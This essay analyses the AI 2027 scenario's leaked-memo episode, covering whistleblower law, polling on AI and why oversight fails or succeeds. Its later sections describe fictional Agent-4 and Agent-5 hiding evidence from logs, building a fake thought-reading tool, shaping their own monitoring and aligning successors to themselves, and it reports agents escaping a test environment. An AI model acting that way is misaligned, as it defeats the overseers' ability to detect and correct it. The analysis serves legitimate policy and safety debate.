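The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects some disclosures to the press, but a researcher in San Francisco would be unwise to rely on it. It covers workers who report breaches of certain EU laws, which since August 2026 have included the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. A worker may go public if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report, or if there is reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger. The memo might meet the second condition, but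 it describes a dangerous AI without alleging a breach of EU law, and OpenBrain uses Agent-4 in the United States. The directive also doesn't change the rules on classified information.

| Rules | Status in late 2026 | Memo given to an authority | Memo given to the Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | in force | probably protected, if the employee is "covered" | not protected |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | pending | would be protected, if the disclosure is lawful | would not be protected |
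| Whistleblower Directive and AI Act (EU) | in force | only for reports of a breach of EU law | possible in principle, very unlikely here |

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Common Dreams' account of the story, the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In July, OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had let METR examine its internal records of the incident, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact at the company.

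The researchers wrote to OpenAI's board members and several of its safety bodies on 8 October, saying that they had acted in good faith and hadn't mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. OpenAI was still working out its policies for such an investigation during this one. The researchers also denied being the source of The Information's article and worried that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They urged the company to keep its outside evaluators and preserve its ability to monitor its models.

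By their accounts, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied it, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang was dismissed on the stated grounds that she had accessed an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she replied that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and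 that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake she told the executive immediately.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it encouraged critical debate and would remain forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They praised the three for their work and willingness to challenge ideas. They also agreed with the letter about monitoring and said the company was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

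OpenAI gave few details, saying that it generally keeps individual employment matters private. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company did tell NPR that the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

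Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have evidence the letter doesn't include, and protecting employees' privacy is an ordinary reason not to publish it. But two of the researchers say they never received a specific allegation they could answer. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

The federal bill would have made the dispute easier to settle. It borrows its burden of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. An employee must show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. OpenAI would have had to present its evidence to the Department of Labor or a court. Korbak's warnings to his superiors might well count as protected reports. His conversations with METR probably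 wouldn't, because METR is a private organisation and the bill protects only reports to authorities or to people inside the company.

OpenAI hasn't publicly accused any of the three of giving documents to a newspaper, but they still lost their jobs. An employer would consider what OpenBrain's leaker did much more serious, and the leaker would almost certainly lose both job and clearance if caught. Prosecution is harder to predict, because it depends on whether the material was classified and whether an administration under attack for hiding Agent-4 wants to put the person who revealed it on trial.

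The other alignment researchers seem to fare better. After the leak, the concerned researchers can still brief the Oversight Committee, so OpenBrain evidently hasn't dismissed them all. Congress also subpoenas members of the alignment team, which gives them a lawful way to say what they know. The federal bill, if it had passed by then, would protect those who testify.

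## The outrage: public opinion, Congress and foreign governments

The public already dislikes OpenBrain when the Times story appears. In July 2027, when the company announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, 25% of Americans approve of it, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure. The public still sees AI as a scheme by big technology companies to steal their jobs. By August, OpenBrain's net approval (approval minus disapproval) is falling from −35 towards −40. The White House, aware that AI is unpopular, offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to a booming stock market and concentrates on beating China.

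Few people therefore have to change their minds in October, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots add to the backlash. The bots have spent years trying to turn Americans against AI, so the July figures already include any effect they had by then, and the scenario gives no way to separate that effect from domestic hostility. The bots may also harm the cause they promote, because anyone defending OpenBrain could point to them and call the outrage a foreign operation, although nobody in the story does.

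### Congress and the allies

The technology industry and the intelligence agencies give Congress the usual arguments that there is an arms race, AGI is inevitable, and the United States has to get there first. Congress doesn't believe them. It sends subpoenas to administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority, citing job loss, misalignment and the AI's dangerous capabilities.

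Most of these legislators seem to belong to the opposition party. They may well be sincere, but they also have a partisan reason to attack an administration that hid Agent-4, and they don't run the agencies that deal with OpenBrain. A subpoena can force someone to testify or hand over documents, but it can't switch off an AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider Congress too slow and divided to do much more in time.

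Foreign allies are angry for a different reason. They learn from the Times story that Washington has been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models. In August, the White House gave its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) some useful information and limited access to isolated copies of Agent-3, to build goodwill in case of a conflict with China. A month later, OpenBrain had Agent-4. European leaders blame Washington for "creating rogue AGI". They call for a pause at a series of international summits, and China, Russia, India and Israel back the demand.

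These governments agree on a pause, but they probably don't all want the same thing. Britain had an agreement with OpenBrain about seeing new models and might settle for access to Agent-4 and a say in how the company uses it. China is behind in the race, so a pause in the United States would help it whether or not it fears Agent-4. China may still be sincere, since it approached American diplomats about an arms control treaty in August and got nowhere. But because China is the United States' main rival, its demand for a pause gives officials in Washington an easy reason to ignore the summit.

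### Four worries with different remedies

The legislators' three reasons for stopping AI require different remedies, as do the alarms in the Times story. The White House also worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful and may not share the country's aims.

| Worry | What would satisfy it | Could OpenBrain keep using Agent-4? |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | limits on selling AI labour, income support, retraining | yes |
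| Dangerous capabilities | keeping the model away from terrorists and thieves | yes |
| Private power | government control of OpenBrain | yes, with officials in charge |
| Misalignment | no use of Agent-4 until someone can verify its goals | no |

Someone who has lost a job to AI gains little if OpenBrain stops using Agent-4. AI now does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, according to a footnote by Kokotajlo and Lifland, but it does them with models sold to customers, and Agent-4 isn't for sale. That worker would more likely want a law regulating Agent-3-mini, or financial help. AI has also created some jobs. Unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year, which is well within its historical range, and economists disagree about the overall effect.

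The worry about private power could even increase the use of Agent-4. If the problem is that a company controls the world's most powerful AI, the solution is for the government to control it instead. An official who has just gained that control has a new reason to want the AI to keep working.

The opposition is large because people have such different worries, but this also lets the administration satisfy much of it while Agent-4 keeps running. A minority of the outraged want exactly what the safety team wants, and the scenario doesn't specify how large that minority is.

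### Disapproval, salience and organised demand

Approval ratings don't measure salience, political scientists' term for how high an issue ranks among someone's concerns. A voter can disapprove of OpenBrain and still choose a candidate because of petrol prices, so a politician can ignore that voter's opinion of AI without losing the vote.

Even an issue that many people care about may not produce an organised demand, in which a group asks for a particular decision from someone who can make it, and has leverage if that person refuses. The clearest example of such a demand in the October chapter comes from OpenBrain's staff. The White House considers replacing the company's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense employee protests. The employees, at most a few thousand people, get what they want because the government needs their work and they all ask for the same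 thing. The anti-AI protest in Washington in late 2026 draws 10,000 people, but the scenario doesn't mention any result.

AI 2027 uses a real Gallup poll to measure salience. Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list, and Gallup then sorts the answers into categories. People can name more than one problem, so the percentages add up to well over 100.

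After the leak, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that this puts AI at the top of the poll for the first time. The same share would have put AI second in October 2026, when 26% named the government and 17% the cost of living, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

Still, 20% is a large share for a problem that people have to name unprompted. In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46% of Americans named terrorism, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the share naming the government, Congress and politicians rose by nine percentage points, to 29%. In AI 2027, the share naming AI rises by 16 points from 4% earlier in 2027, almost twice the rise after the Capitol attack. The leak may not account for all of that rise, because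 Agent-3-mini came out only three months earlier and people have had that time to watch it do their jobs.

The 20% figure also doesn't show what those people want. Someone who fears that China will get a superhuman AI first could answer "AI" too. Similarly, officials in the administration consider AI a high priority and want more of it. In February 2027 it rises from fifth to second on their list of priorities because the Department of Defense has seen how well Agent-2 can hack.

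### The dispute over the 4%

Soon after publication, Philip, who hosts the YouTube channel AI Explained, objected to the lower figure. He thought the scenario underestimated how unhappy the public would be about AIs that can hack on their own. The AI 2027 team stood by its forecast that only 4% would name AI in Gallup's poll in 2027, because the most frightening capabilities would stay secret and the poll is hard to move even for problems that worry many people. Climate change had drawn 1% the month before, and the team doubted that an autonomous hacker AI would cause more than four times as much concern.

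The comparison with climate change is good, but it doesn't quite answer Philip, because he was talking about discontent and the team replied with a measure of salience. Many Americans worry about the climate and say it affects their vote when a pollster asks, but very few bring it up themselves. The public could likewise be as angry about hacker AIs as Philip expected while the Gallup figure stayed at 4% or lower.

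Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, had the opposite doubt. According to the team's summary of his *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he expected the public not to take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models, and AI companies to be more popular than OpenBrain is in the scenario. The team replied that OpenAI's net approval was already −24 in spring 2025 and would probably get worse once people started losing jobs. Harms also thought that companies would release models as good as Agent-3 instead of keeping them in-house. If he is right, a leak would reveal less, which would also make the shock in October 2027 smaller.

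### What Gallup found in 2026

Real events have since tested part of this. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and more reports of AIs misbehaving followed over the next few months. In Gallup's October 2026 table, "Advancement of computers/technology" was at 1%, the same as climate change.

That line is an imprecise measure of concern about AI. Gallup has no separate category for AI and doesn't seem to have published a rule for classifying answers about it. The answer "artificial intelligence" probably goes under computers and technology, but "AI is taking our jobs" might go under unemployment, which was also at 1% in October. Unusual answers might go under other non-economic problems.

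We can put a rough ceiling on the share of answers in these categories that were about AI. Gallup (2026), published in July, shows that the leftover category ranged from 2% to 9% over the first seven months of the year. If it was at 9% in October, and every answer in it was about AI, as well as every answer about technology and unemployment, the total would be 11%, a little over half of the scenario's 20%. That assumption is very generous, because the leftover category includes every problem too rare or odd to have its own line. The technology line never rose above 1% in those seven months and rounded to zero in most of them. The true share naming AI in October was probably a few per cent at most. Gallup would presumably also have given AI its own line well before it reached 20%.

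The AI 2027 team's claim that the poll is hard to move therefore looks right, and their 4% may turn out to be too high. Their other reason, secrecy, fits 2026 less well, because companies disclosed many of these incidents and newspapers covered them, yet hardly anyone named AI as the country's main problem.

This matters for the 20% figure because a leak can only remove secrecy. If people don't name AI because they don't know what it can do, telling them should raise the figure a lot. If they don't name it because the cost of living and the government bother them more, a front-page story has to compete for attention with those problems, which will still be there next month. The evidence from 2026 fits the second explanation better.

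A jump to 20% is still possible in the scenario. A report that the most capable AI in the country may be scheming against its makers is more alarming than a hacking incident the company has already dealt with. By October 2027 many people have also lost their jobs to AI, and personal experience may affect the poll more than news does. Unemployment would then explain at least as much of the jump as the memo would.

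### What Americans say when asked about AI

When pollsters ask about AI directly, far more people express concern. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll that the Associated Press and the research institute NORC published in October 2026. Of US adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI.

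This is hard to reconcile with Harms's view that the public wouldn't take AI seriously, at least if poll answers are a good measure of that. In mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

Opinion on the pace of AI was much the same before the summer's incidents. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held this view. In an early May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% said AI was moving too fast. The questions differ, so small differences in the results mean little, but months of news about rogue AIs produced no visible surge. Most people who might object to the pace of AI may have already done so.

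The parties may be moving apart, however. Around the end of May, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the October AP-NORC poll, the figures were about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. The different questions could explain some or all of this change. It would also fit with Republican voters following Trump, who opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. In the scenario, too, the opposition party takes up the cause more than the President's party does. If people come to see stopping Agent-4 as an opposition demand, the President's supporters have a reason to reject it.

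Attitudes towards the companies have also worsened. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had declined, and that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 7 in 10 Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Fewer people worry about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology would make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. These results make OpenBrain's ratings in the scenario look plausible.

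### Slower, but ahead of China

In October 2027, OpenBrain has to weigh the risk from Agent-4 against the risk of losing the lead to China. Pollsters have asked Americans about a similar choice in several polls, and the answers depend a lot on the wording of the question.

CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down, but most also thought that the United States had to develop it faster than China. Someone who holds both views could take either side of the argument over Agent-4. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults rated competing with China as highly important, while 8 in 10 gave that rating to human control.

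In a December 2025 Fox News poll that made voters choose, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. This is the closest of these questions to the one OpenBrain faces, and it suggests that the safety team's side would start with a large majority. That majority might not survive a campaign, because respondents gave up nothing by choosing the careful approach and nobody told them that the rival was two months behind.

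Support for a pause also depends on the wording. A survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that the technology is safe. A pause with a condition attached sounds more reasonable than stopping for good, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the CBS one. The safety team's proposal is milder than either, because OpenBrain would go back to Agent-3 and keep working.

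People agree even less about who should act. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the President, while about 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center offered only two choices, and 52% wanted the federal government to lead instead of the states. It also found that 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on AI. A senator can tell from these polls that voters want action, but not which action they want or whether they would reward the senator for taking it.

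### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Polls before the congressional elections of 3 November 2026 gave candidates little reason to expect disapproval of AI to turn into votes, even though the elections followed months of bad news about it. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. The day before the vote, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs also ranked well ahead of AI.

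Congressional staff had reached the same view months earlier. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior staff named the three issues they thought would matter most to voters. Only 6% included AI or data centres, against 93% for inflation and the cost of living. Democratic and Republican staff hardly differed on AI. The survey took place in April, before the summer's incidents. It measures what staff believed about voters, but members of Congress act on those beliefs when deciding how to spend their time.

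These polls cannot rule out that AI changed some votes. An issue that ranks tenth nationally can still decide a close race in a district where it ranks second. AI did become a local issue through data centres, which played a prominent part in several major races. A poll that EconoTimes cites found that 72% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

Local opposition to datacenters comes closest to an organised demand of anything in the 2026 polls. The opponents want to stop building on a particular site, they live near each other, and they can vote against the local officials who approve it. Officials can refuse a permit without settling whether an AI is misaligned. But Agent-4 runs in datacenters that OpenBrain has already built, and the people living next to them cannot tell which model is inside.

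## Why the outrage does not stop Agent-4, and the ending in which it does

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 despite the newspaper story, the subpoenas and the foreign summits. AI 2027 never lists the reasons in one place, but its account comes down to five premises:

1. A committee of ten company leaders and officials makes the decision, and Congress and the voters have no say in it.
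2. The evidence is weak enough that anyone who wants to continue can call it inconclusive.
3. DeepCent is only two months behind, so stopping looks like losing.
4. The government gives the public a visible remedy, but not the one the safety team asked for.
5. Congress and other institutions are too slow to act while it still matters.

None of these reasons requires the public to calm down or lose interest. But some are more convincing than others, and in the slowdown ending the same outrage comes before a vote to slow down.

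### Ten people and a defence contract

Until the leak, OpenBrain's leaders alone decide what to do about Agent-4. Afterwards the White House, which was already nervous about the speed of AI progress, wants more control over the company. It expands the government's contract with OpenBrain to set up the Oversight Committee. The contract is an "other transaction agreement", which avoids most of the usual rules for government purchases. It dates from 2026, so the two sides only have to amend it, and Congress doesn't have to pass a law.

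Several government officials sit on the committee alongside the company's leaders. The 6–4 vote implies ten members, but the scenario doesn't specify how many come from each group or how each member votes.

The concerned researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on an AI that may be misaligned, and that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover if OpenBrain keeps trusting it. Their less concerned colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up the lead over China. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests, as a compromise, giving Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed. In the race ending, six of the committee's ten members vote to keep using Agent-4.

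A real administration could probably set up such a committee without Congress. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that the Defense Production Act lets the executive branch compel companies to accept contracts it considers necessary for national defence, and that this might even be enough to put all AGI development under direct government control. A joint committee with a willing company is a much smaller step. Recent policy has also come mainly from the executive branch. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 creating a voluntary system for evaluating the most advanced models and giving the government early access to them. Legislation had worse prospects, as the article's title suggests.

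This premise leaves out the President, though. The White House created the committee and could presumably overrule it, and a month later the President personally turns down a Chinese offer to pause. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later scenario from a project that worked with the AI Futures Project team, the same memo leaks and the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. So the committee protects the decision from Congress much better than from the President, who has to care about public opinion at least a little. But Americans don't vote in another national election until November 2028, 13 months after the leak.

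### What counts as enough evidence

Inconclusive evidence is a reason to continue only if the people who want to stop have to prove their case. The committee could instead have asked OpenBrain to show that Agent-4 was trustworthy, which the company couldn't have done either.

In the later scenario, the government has Agent-4 and a rival company's model test each other for misalignment. Agent-4 removes the most incriminating evidence from its logs beforehand and casts suspicion on its rival, so the human scientists find the results ambiguous. The officials worry about China as much as the Oversight Committee does, but they use a different rule. The White House decides that it can't let an AI keep running if it is "more likely than not to be misaligned", so it stops Agent-4 without proof.

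The committee in the race ending is waiting for evidence that it could probably get only by slowing down. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's researchers eventually get strong evidence that Agent-4 is scheming, but only because the company has already cut Agent-4's copies off from one another and brought in outside experts.

Much still depends on who has to be convinced. AI 2027 describes this later evidence as enough to shut down Agent-4, but a footnote explains that this means enough for OpenBrain's leadership, and that most people would have needed far less. The same presumably applies in October, so a jury of ordinary citizens who read the memo might have voted to stop.

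### Two months ahead of China

The less concerned side argues that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely.

But the White House had already planned a third option in August, which was to use the Defense Production Act to take datacenters from OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise the company's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, against DeepCent's 10%. In the slowdown ending, the government does roughly this. OpenBrain loses its lead by December 2027, but by February 2028 its best AI speeds up algorithmic progress 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's. So on the scenario's assumptions, OpenBrain could stop in October and still regain its lead, though these numbers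 are invented and don't prove that a real company could.

The treaty is also more likely than the less concerned side thinks. China asks about arms control in August, and in November it offers major concessions in return for a pause.

People make the same argument about racing in real life. Fortune (2026) reported in July, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, that experts thought no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The companies therefore wanted the government to hold everyone to the same rules and verify that they slowed down. This is a good argument against asking one company to stop, but it is weaker in the scenario, where officials sit on the committee and the government can restrain OpenBrain's American competitors.

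That leaves China, where the premise looks stronger in reality than in the story. In the scenario, China wants a treaty because it has a tenth of the world's computing power and is falling further behind, and its leader later becomes afraid of misalignment too. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) found that Beijing had so far shown no sign of wanting to slow down and had spent the year closing the gap. If China thinks it is catching up, it has less reason to ask for a pause.

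### Oversight in place of a stop

After setting up the committee, the White House tells the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control but the government has now established much-needed oversight. OpenBrain says it is adding safety measures that will make its AI more capable and more trustworthy. Both announcements are partly true, since the committee exists and the company does modify the Spec and retrain Agent-4 a little with a new technique. After these changes, the warning signs go away.

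In the story, the retraining only teaches Agent-4 to avoid setting off the alarms. The warning signs go away, just as they would if its goals had been fixed. This leaves OpenBrain worse off than before, because it still has a misaligned AI but no longer has the evidence that made people suspicious. Agent-4 also acts more carefully to avoid proving the safety team right.

It isn't clear that any of this satisfies the public. The scenario never describes people calming down after the announcement, and most Americans still want talks with China a month later. The extra training and monitoring may matter more to the committee. A member who is uneasy about the memo but doesn't want to lose to China can vote for these measures and feel that they deal with the problem.

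Critics have accused real politicians of doing something similar. Kak and Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, called a series of nine "insight forums" on AI a "stalling tactic". They argued that the forums diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry. The forums produced no binding law, but that doesn't show that anyone meant to stall, or that Congress would have passed a law without them.

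People do not always accept a compromise in place of what they want. In summer 2025, a bill before the Senate would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. According to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz reportedly agreed on a compromise version on 30 June. By the end of the day, Blackburn was leading the effort to remove the provision, and at around 4:30 the next morning the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

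The opponents of that provision had some advantages that the opponents of Agent-4 lack. They all wanted the same passage deleted, and anyone could check afterwards whether it was gone, while nobody outside OpenBrain can check whether Agent-4's retraining worked. Deleting the passage also left the law as it was, whereas stopping Agent-4 means giving up something OpenBrain already relies on.

### A century of progress in two years

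By September, OpenBrain is making a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. The first newspaper story based on Edward Snowden's documents about government surveillance appeared in June 2013, and Congress took two years to pass the main law in response, the USA FREEDOM Act. In those 104 or so weeks, OpenBrain would make about a century of ordinary algorithmic progress at its September rate.

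The table converts some other delays in the same way. The last column is lower because growth in computing power, the other main source of AI progress, hasn't sped up.

| Delay | Length | Algorithmic progress | All AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the leak to Agent-5 | about 1 month | about 4 years | about 2 years |
| Between the summaries of internal-use risks that companies send to California under SB 53 (default schedule) | 3 months | 13 years | 6–7 years |
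| From the leak to the next national election | 13 months | about 56 years | about 28 years |
| From Snowden's first story to the USA FREEDOM Act | 2 years | about 104 years | about 52 years |

The century figure is a conversion rather than a forecast, because AI research would run into diminishing returns long before it had made a century of progress at today's pace. AI 2027 gives the example of a field in which ordinary scientists would hit such limits after five to ten years, and an AI working 50 times as fast would hit them after five to ten weeks. OpenBrain is already close to the limits of what it can do with Agent-4's design. The point about Congress doesn't depend on the century figure, though, because Agent-5 arrives in November, which leaves about a month to stop Agent-4 from designing its successor.

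Congress rarely passes a major law in a month, but institutions can move fast when they already have the authority they need. The Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws overnight because the bill was already in front of it. The Oversight Committee votes in the same month as the leak. In the later scenario, an AI's change to hospital software kills four patients in the spring, and Congress responds by requiring AI companies to give the Department of Energy access to their models for national security evaluations. When the memo leaks in October, the department can supervise tests that take only a week, with AIs doing most of the work.

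So institutions are too slow if they have to start from nothing after the leak. A law passed the year before could have given someone outside the company the power to inspect Agent-4 or suspend its use.

### After the vote to continue

After losing the vote, the safety team keeps looking for ways to catch misalignment and to test whether the fixes worked. Older AIs read most of Agent-4's research, understand some of it and flag some of its lies. When the humans ask for an explanation, Agent-4 pretends that the research is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing answers. The researchers grow more suspicious and write more urgent memos, but the company ignores these as it did the many before them, and the scenario mentions no second leak.

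In November, after some debate, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5, which secretly serves Agent-4. Older models still monitor it, but Agent-2, which does most of the monitoring, is far less capable than Agent-5. Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring system. It can read the company's messages and email, so it knows what evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop, and it makes sure that none appears. It builds a fake tool for reading its thoughts, which gives the right answer in every test but always reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless, and people who suspect a trick sound like conspiracy theorists.

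From then on, the evidence can't become conclusive, because the AI under suspicion decides what the committee sees. Nothing bad seems to have happened, China is still close behind, and the members have already decided that things are probably fine, so they don't need much persuading.

DeepCent is now three months behind, and China badly wants a pause. Its leader understands that a sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions. Most Americans support negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees.

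This failure is more serious than the one in October. The public had several different complaints then, but now there is a specific proposal, a foreign government willing to accept it, and majority support at home. The argument about China has also changed. A month earlier, it was that OpenBrain couldn't stop because its lead was too small, and now it is that OpenBrain shouldn't stop because its lead is growing. If both are reasons to continue, it is hard to see what size of lead would ever allow a pause.

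By the end of the year, senior politicians and military leaders with access to Agent-5 talk to it for hours every day. A few people warn that it is gathering power, but others remember that earlier warnings about AI-designed bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes never came true. AI 2027 describes December 2027, at most three months after the leak, as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their own future.

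By mid-2028, people who worry about AI safety have become "the butt of jokes". In an example exchange in a footnote, one person says that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases (the formal arguments that a system is safe) and that some of the assumptions look wrong. The other replies that the safety cases are convincing and nothing bad has happened so far. But Agent-5 would behave well at this stage whether it was aligned or only waiting until humans couldn't stop it, and in 2030 its successor kills almost everyone.

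### The vote to slow down

In the slowdown ending, after the same leak, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. AI 2027 attributes this to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment. If the other eight vote the same way in both endings, only two members change sides.

Public pressure alone can't explain why two members vote differently in the two endings, since the outrage is the same before both votes. Something else has to differ, such as how frightened they are or how much they care about the next election. But there would have been no vote if the government hadn't demanded a formal role in OpenBrain's decisions, and the leak helped persuade it to do so. When OpenBrain's executives decided on their own in September, they were interested in the safety team's proposal but still kept Agent-4 running.

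Even this vote doesn't shut down Agent-4 immediately, because the faction that wants to go faster is still strong. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. The copies now have to write to each other in English, so humans and weaker AIs can read every message. Many copies have to invent new lies to cover old ones. The alignment team collects these lies and uses them to train a better lie detector.

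OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five and makes groupthink less likely. They take frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them, and ask each one the same questions about its research. At first the copies all claim that the work is too complicated for humans to understand. But they can't coordinate on the details, and they contradict each other under follow-up questions. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read an AI's mind and had hidden this so that it could align the next AI to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older models.

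Safer-1, which replaces Agent-4, speeds up algorithmic progress 20-fold rather than 70-fold. It is still misaligned, but it thinks in English, so the researchers can see any substantial plotting and study what went wrong. By January 2028 they have used it to develop Safer-2, which is aligned. The safety team had asked for roughly this approach in September.

The President and OpenBrain's chief executive announce that they are taking safety very seriously. People aren't satisfied, but they can't agree on what they want instead. Their demands range from shutting AI down completely to racing faster, and some want the government to save them while others blame it for the whole problem. Congress approves a few payments for workers who have lost their jobs.

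By March 2028, AI is the main issue on voters' minds and most of them want it to stop, but development continues. OpenBrain has superintelligence in April, about four months later than in the race ending. In May it releases a smaller version to the public with secret instructions to improve public opinion of AI. The United States and China fail to reach a deal in December 2027, and their AIs negotiate the one they agree on in July 2028.

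Voters don't get control over the AIs either. The Oversight Committee grows to include the heads of OpenBrain's former competitors and the President, and some of its members fantasise about taking over the world. During the 2028 campaign, the opposition candidate argues that Congress, instead of an unelected committee, should control the AIs. The Vice President answers that Congress is much too slow. This mostly satisfies the public, and he wins the election.

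Before the election, the committee, which exists because of the leak, has to decide who can use its AI for campaign advice. It gives both main parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because it fears that a member would otherwise blow the whistle. The earlier leak may have contributed to that fear.

On the scenario's assumptions, public pressure helps win a delay of about four months. That is enough to save humanity because OpenBrain's researchers use the time to replace an AI that was working against them. The delay would have achieved very little if the company had spent it on more quick fixes.

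### Would a backlash slow AI down earlier?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that AI progress will tend to slow as AI becomes more important. According to the AI 2027 team's summary, he gives three reasons: startups turn into slower corporate service providers, customers use computing power that could have gone to research, and society pushes back. If he is right, public anger could slow AI progress long before there is a memo to leak.

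The team agrees that these effects are real, but says most of the scenario's progress happens in private, before AI has spread much further through society. Leicht expected this answer and argues that companies can't work in private for long, because investors and governments are betting on predictions about AI and will want to see successful products before they pay for the next, larger round of datacenters.

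The team thinks private demonstrations would keep investors interested for the year or so it expects the rapid phase to last. It points out that Safe Superintelligence, a startup that had never made a product, was valued at $30 billion. This isn't a very good comparison, because OpenBrain spends $40 billion on computing in 2026 alone, and a company's valuation isn't money it can spend. But OpenBrain also has $35 billion in revenue that year, so it may not need much outside money the next year. Leicht's argument is better as a reason to doubt that OpenBrain would reach Agent-4 by September 2027. By October the datacenters already exist, and investors who pull out then are unlikely to stop Agent-5 from arriving in November.

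Yitzi, another critic, wrote an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the rapid phase into the next decade. The team replied that this could happen. Suppose each of the three has a 30% chance. A scenario that includes only likely events will leave out all of them, although there is about a 66% chance that at least one happens if they are independent. The chance of all three, as in Yitzi's story, is under 3%. (A war over Taiwan would probably also crash the stock market, so the real chance of getting both is higher than independence suggests.)

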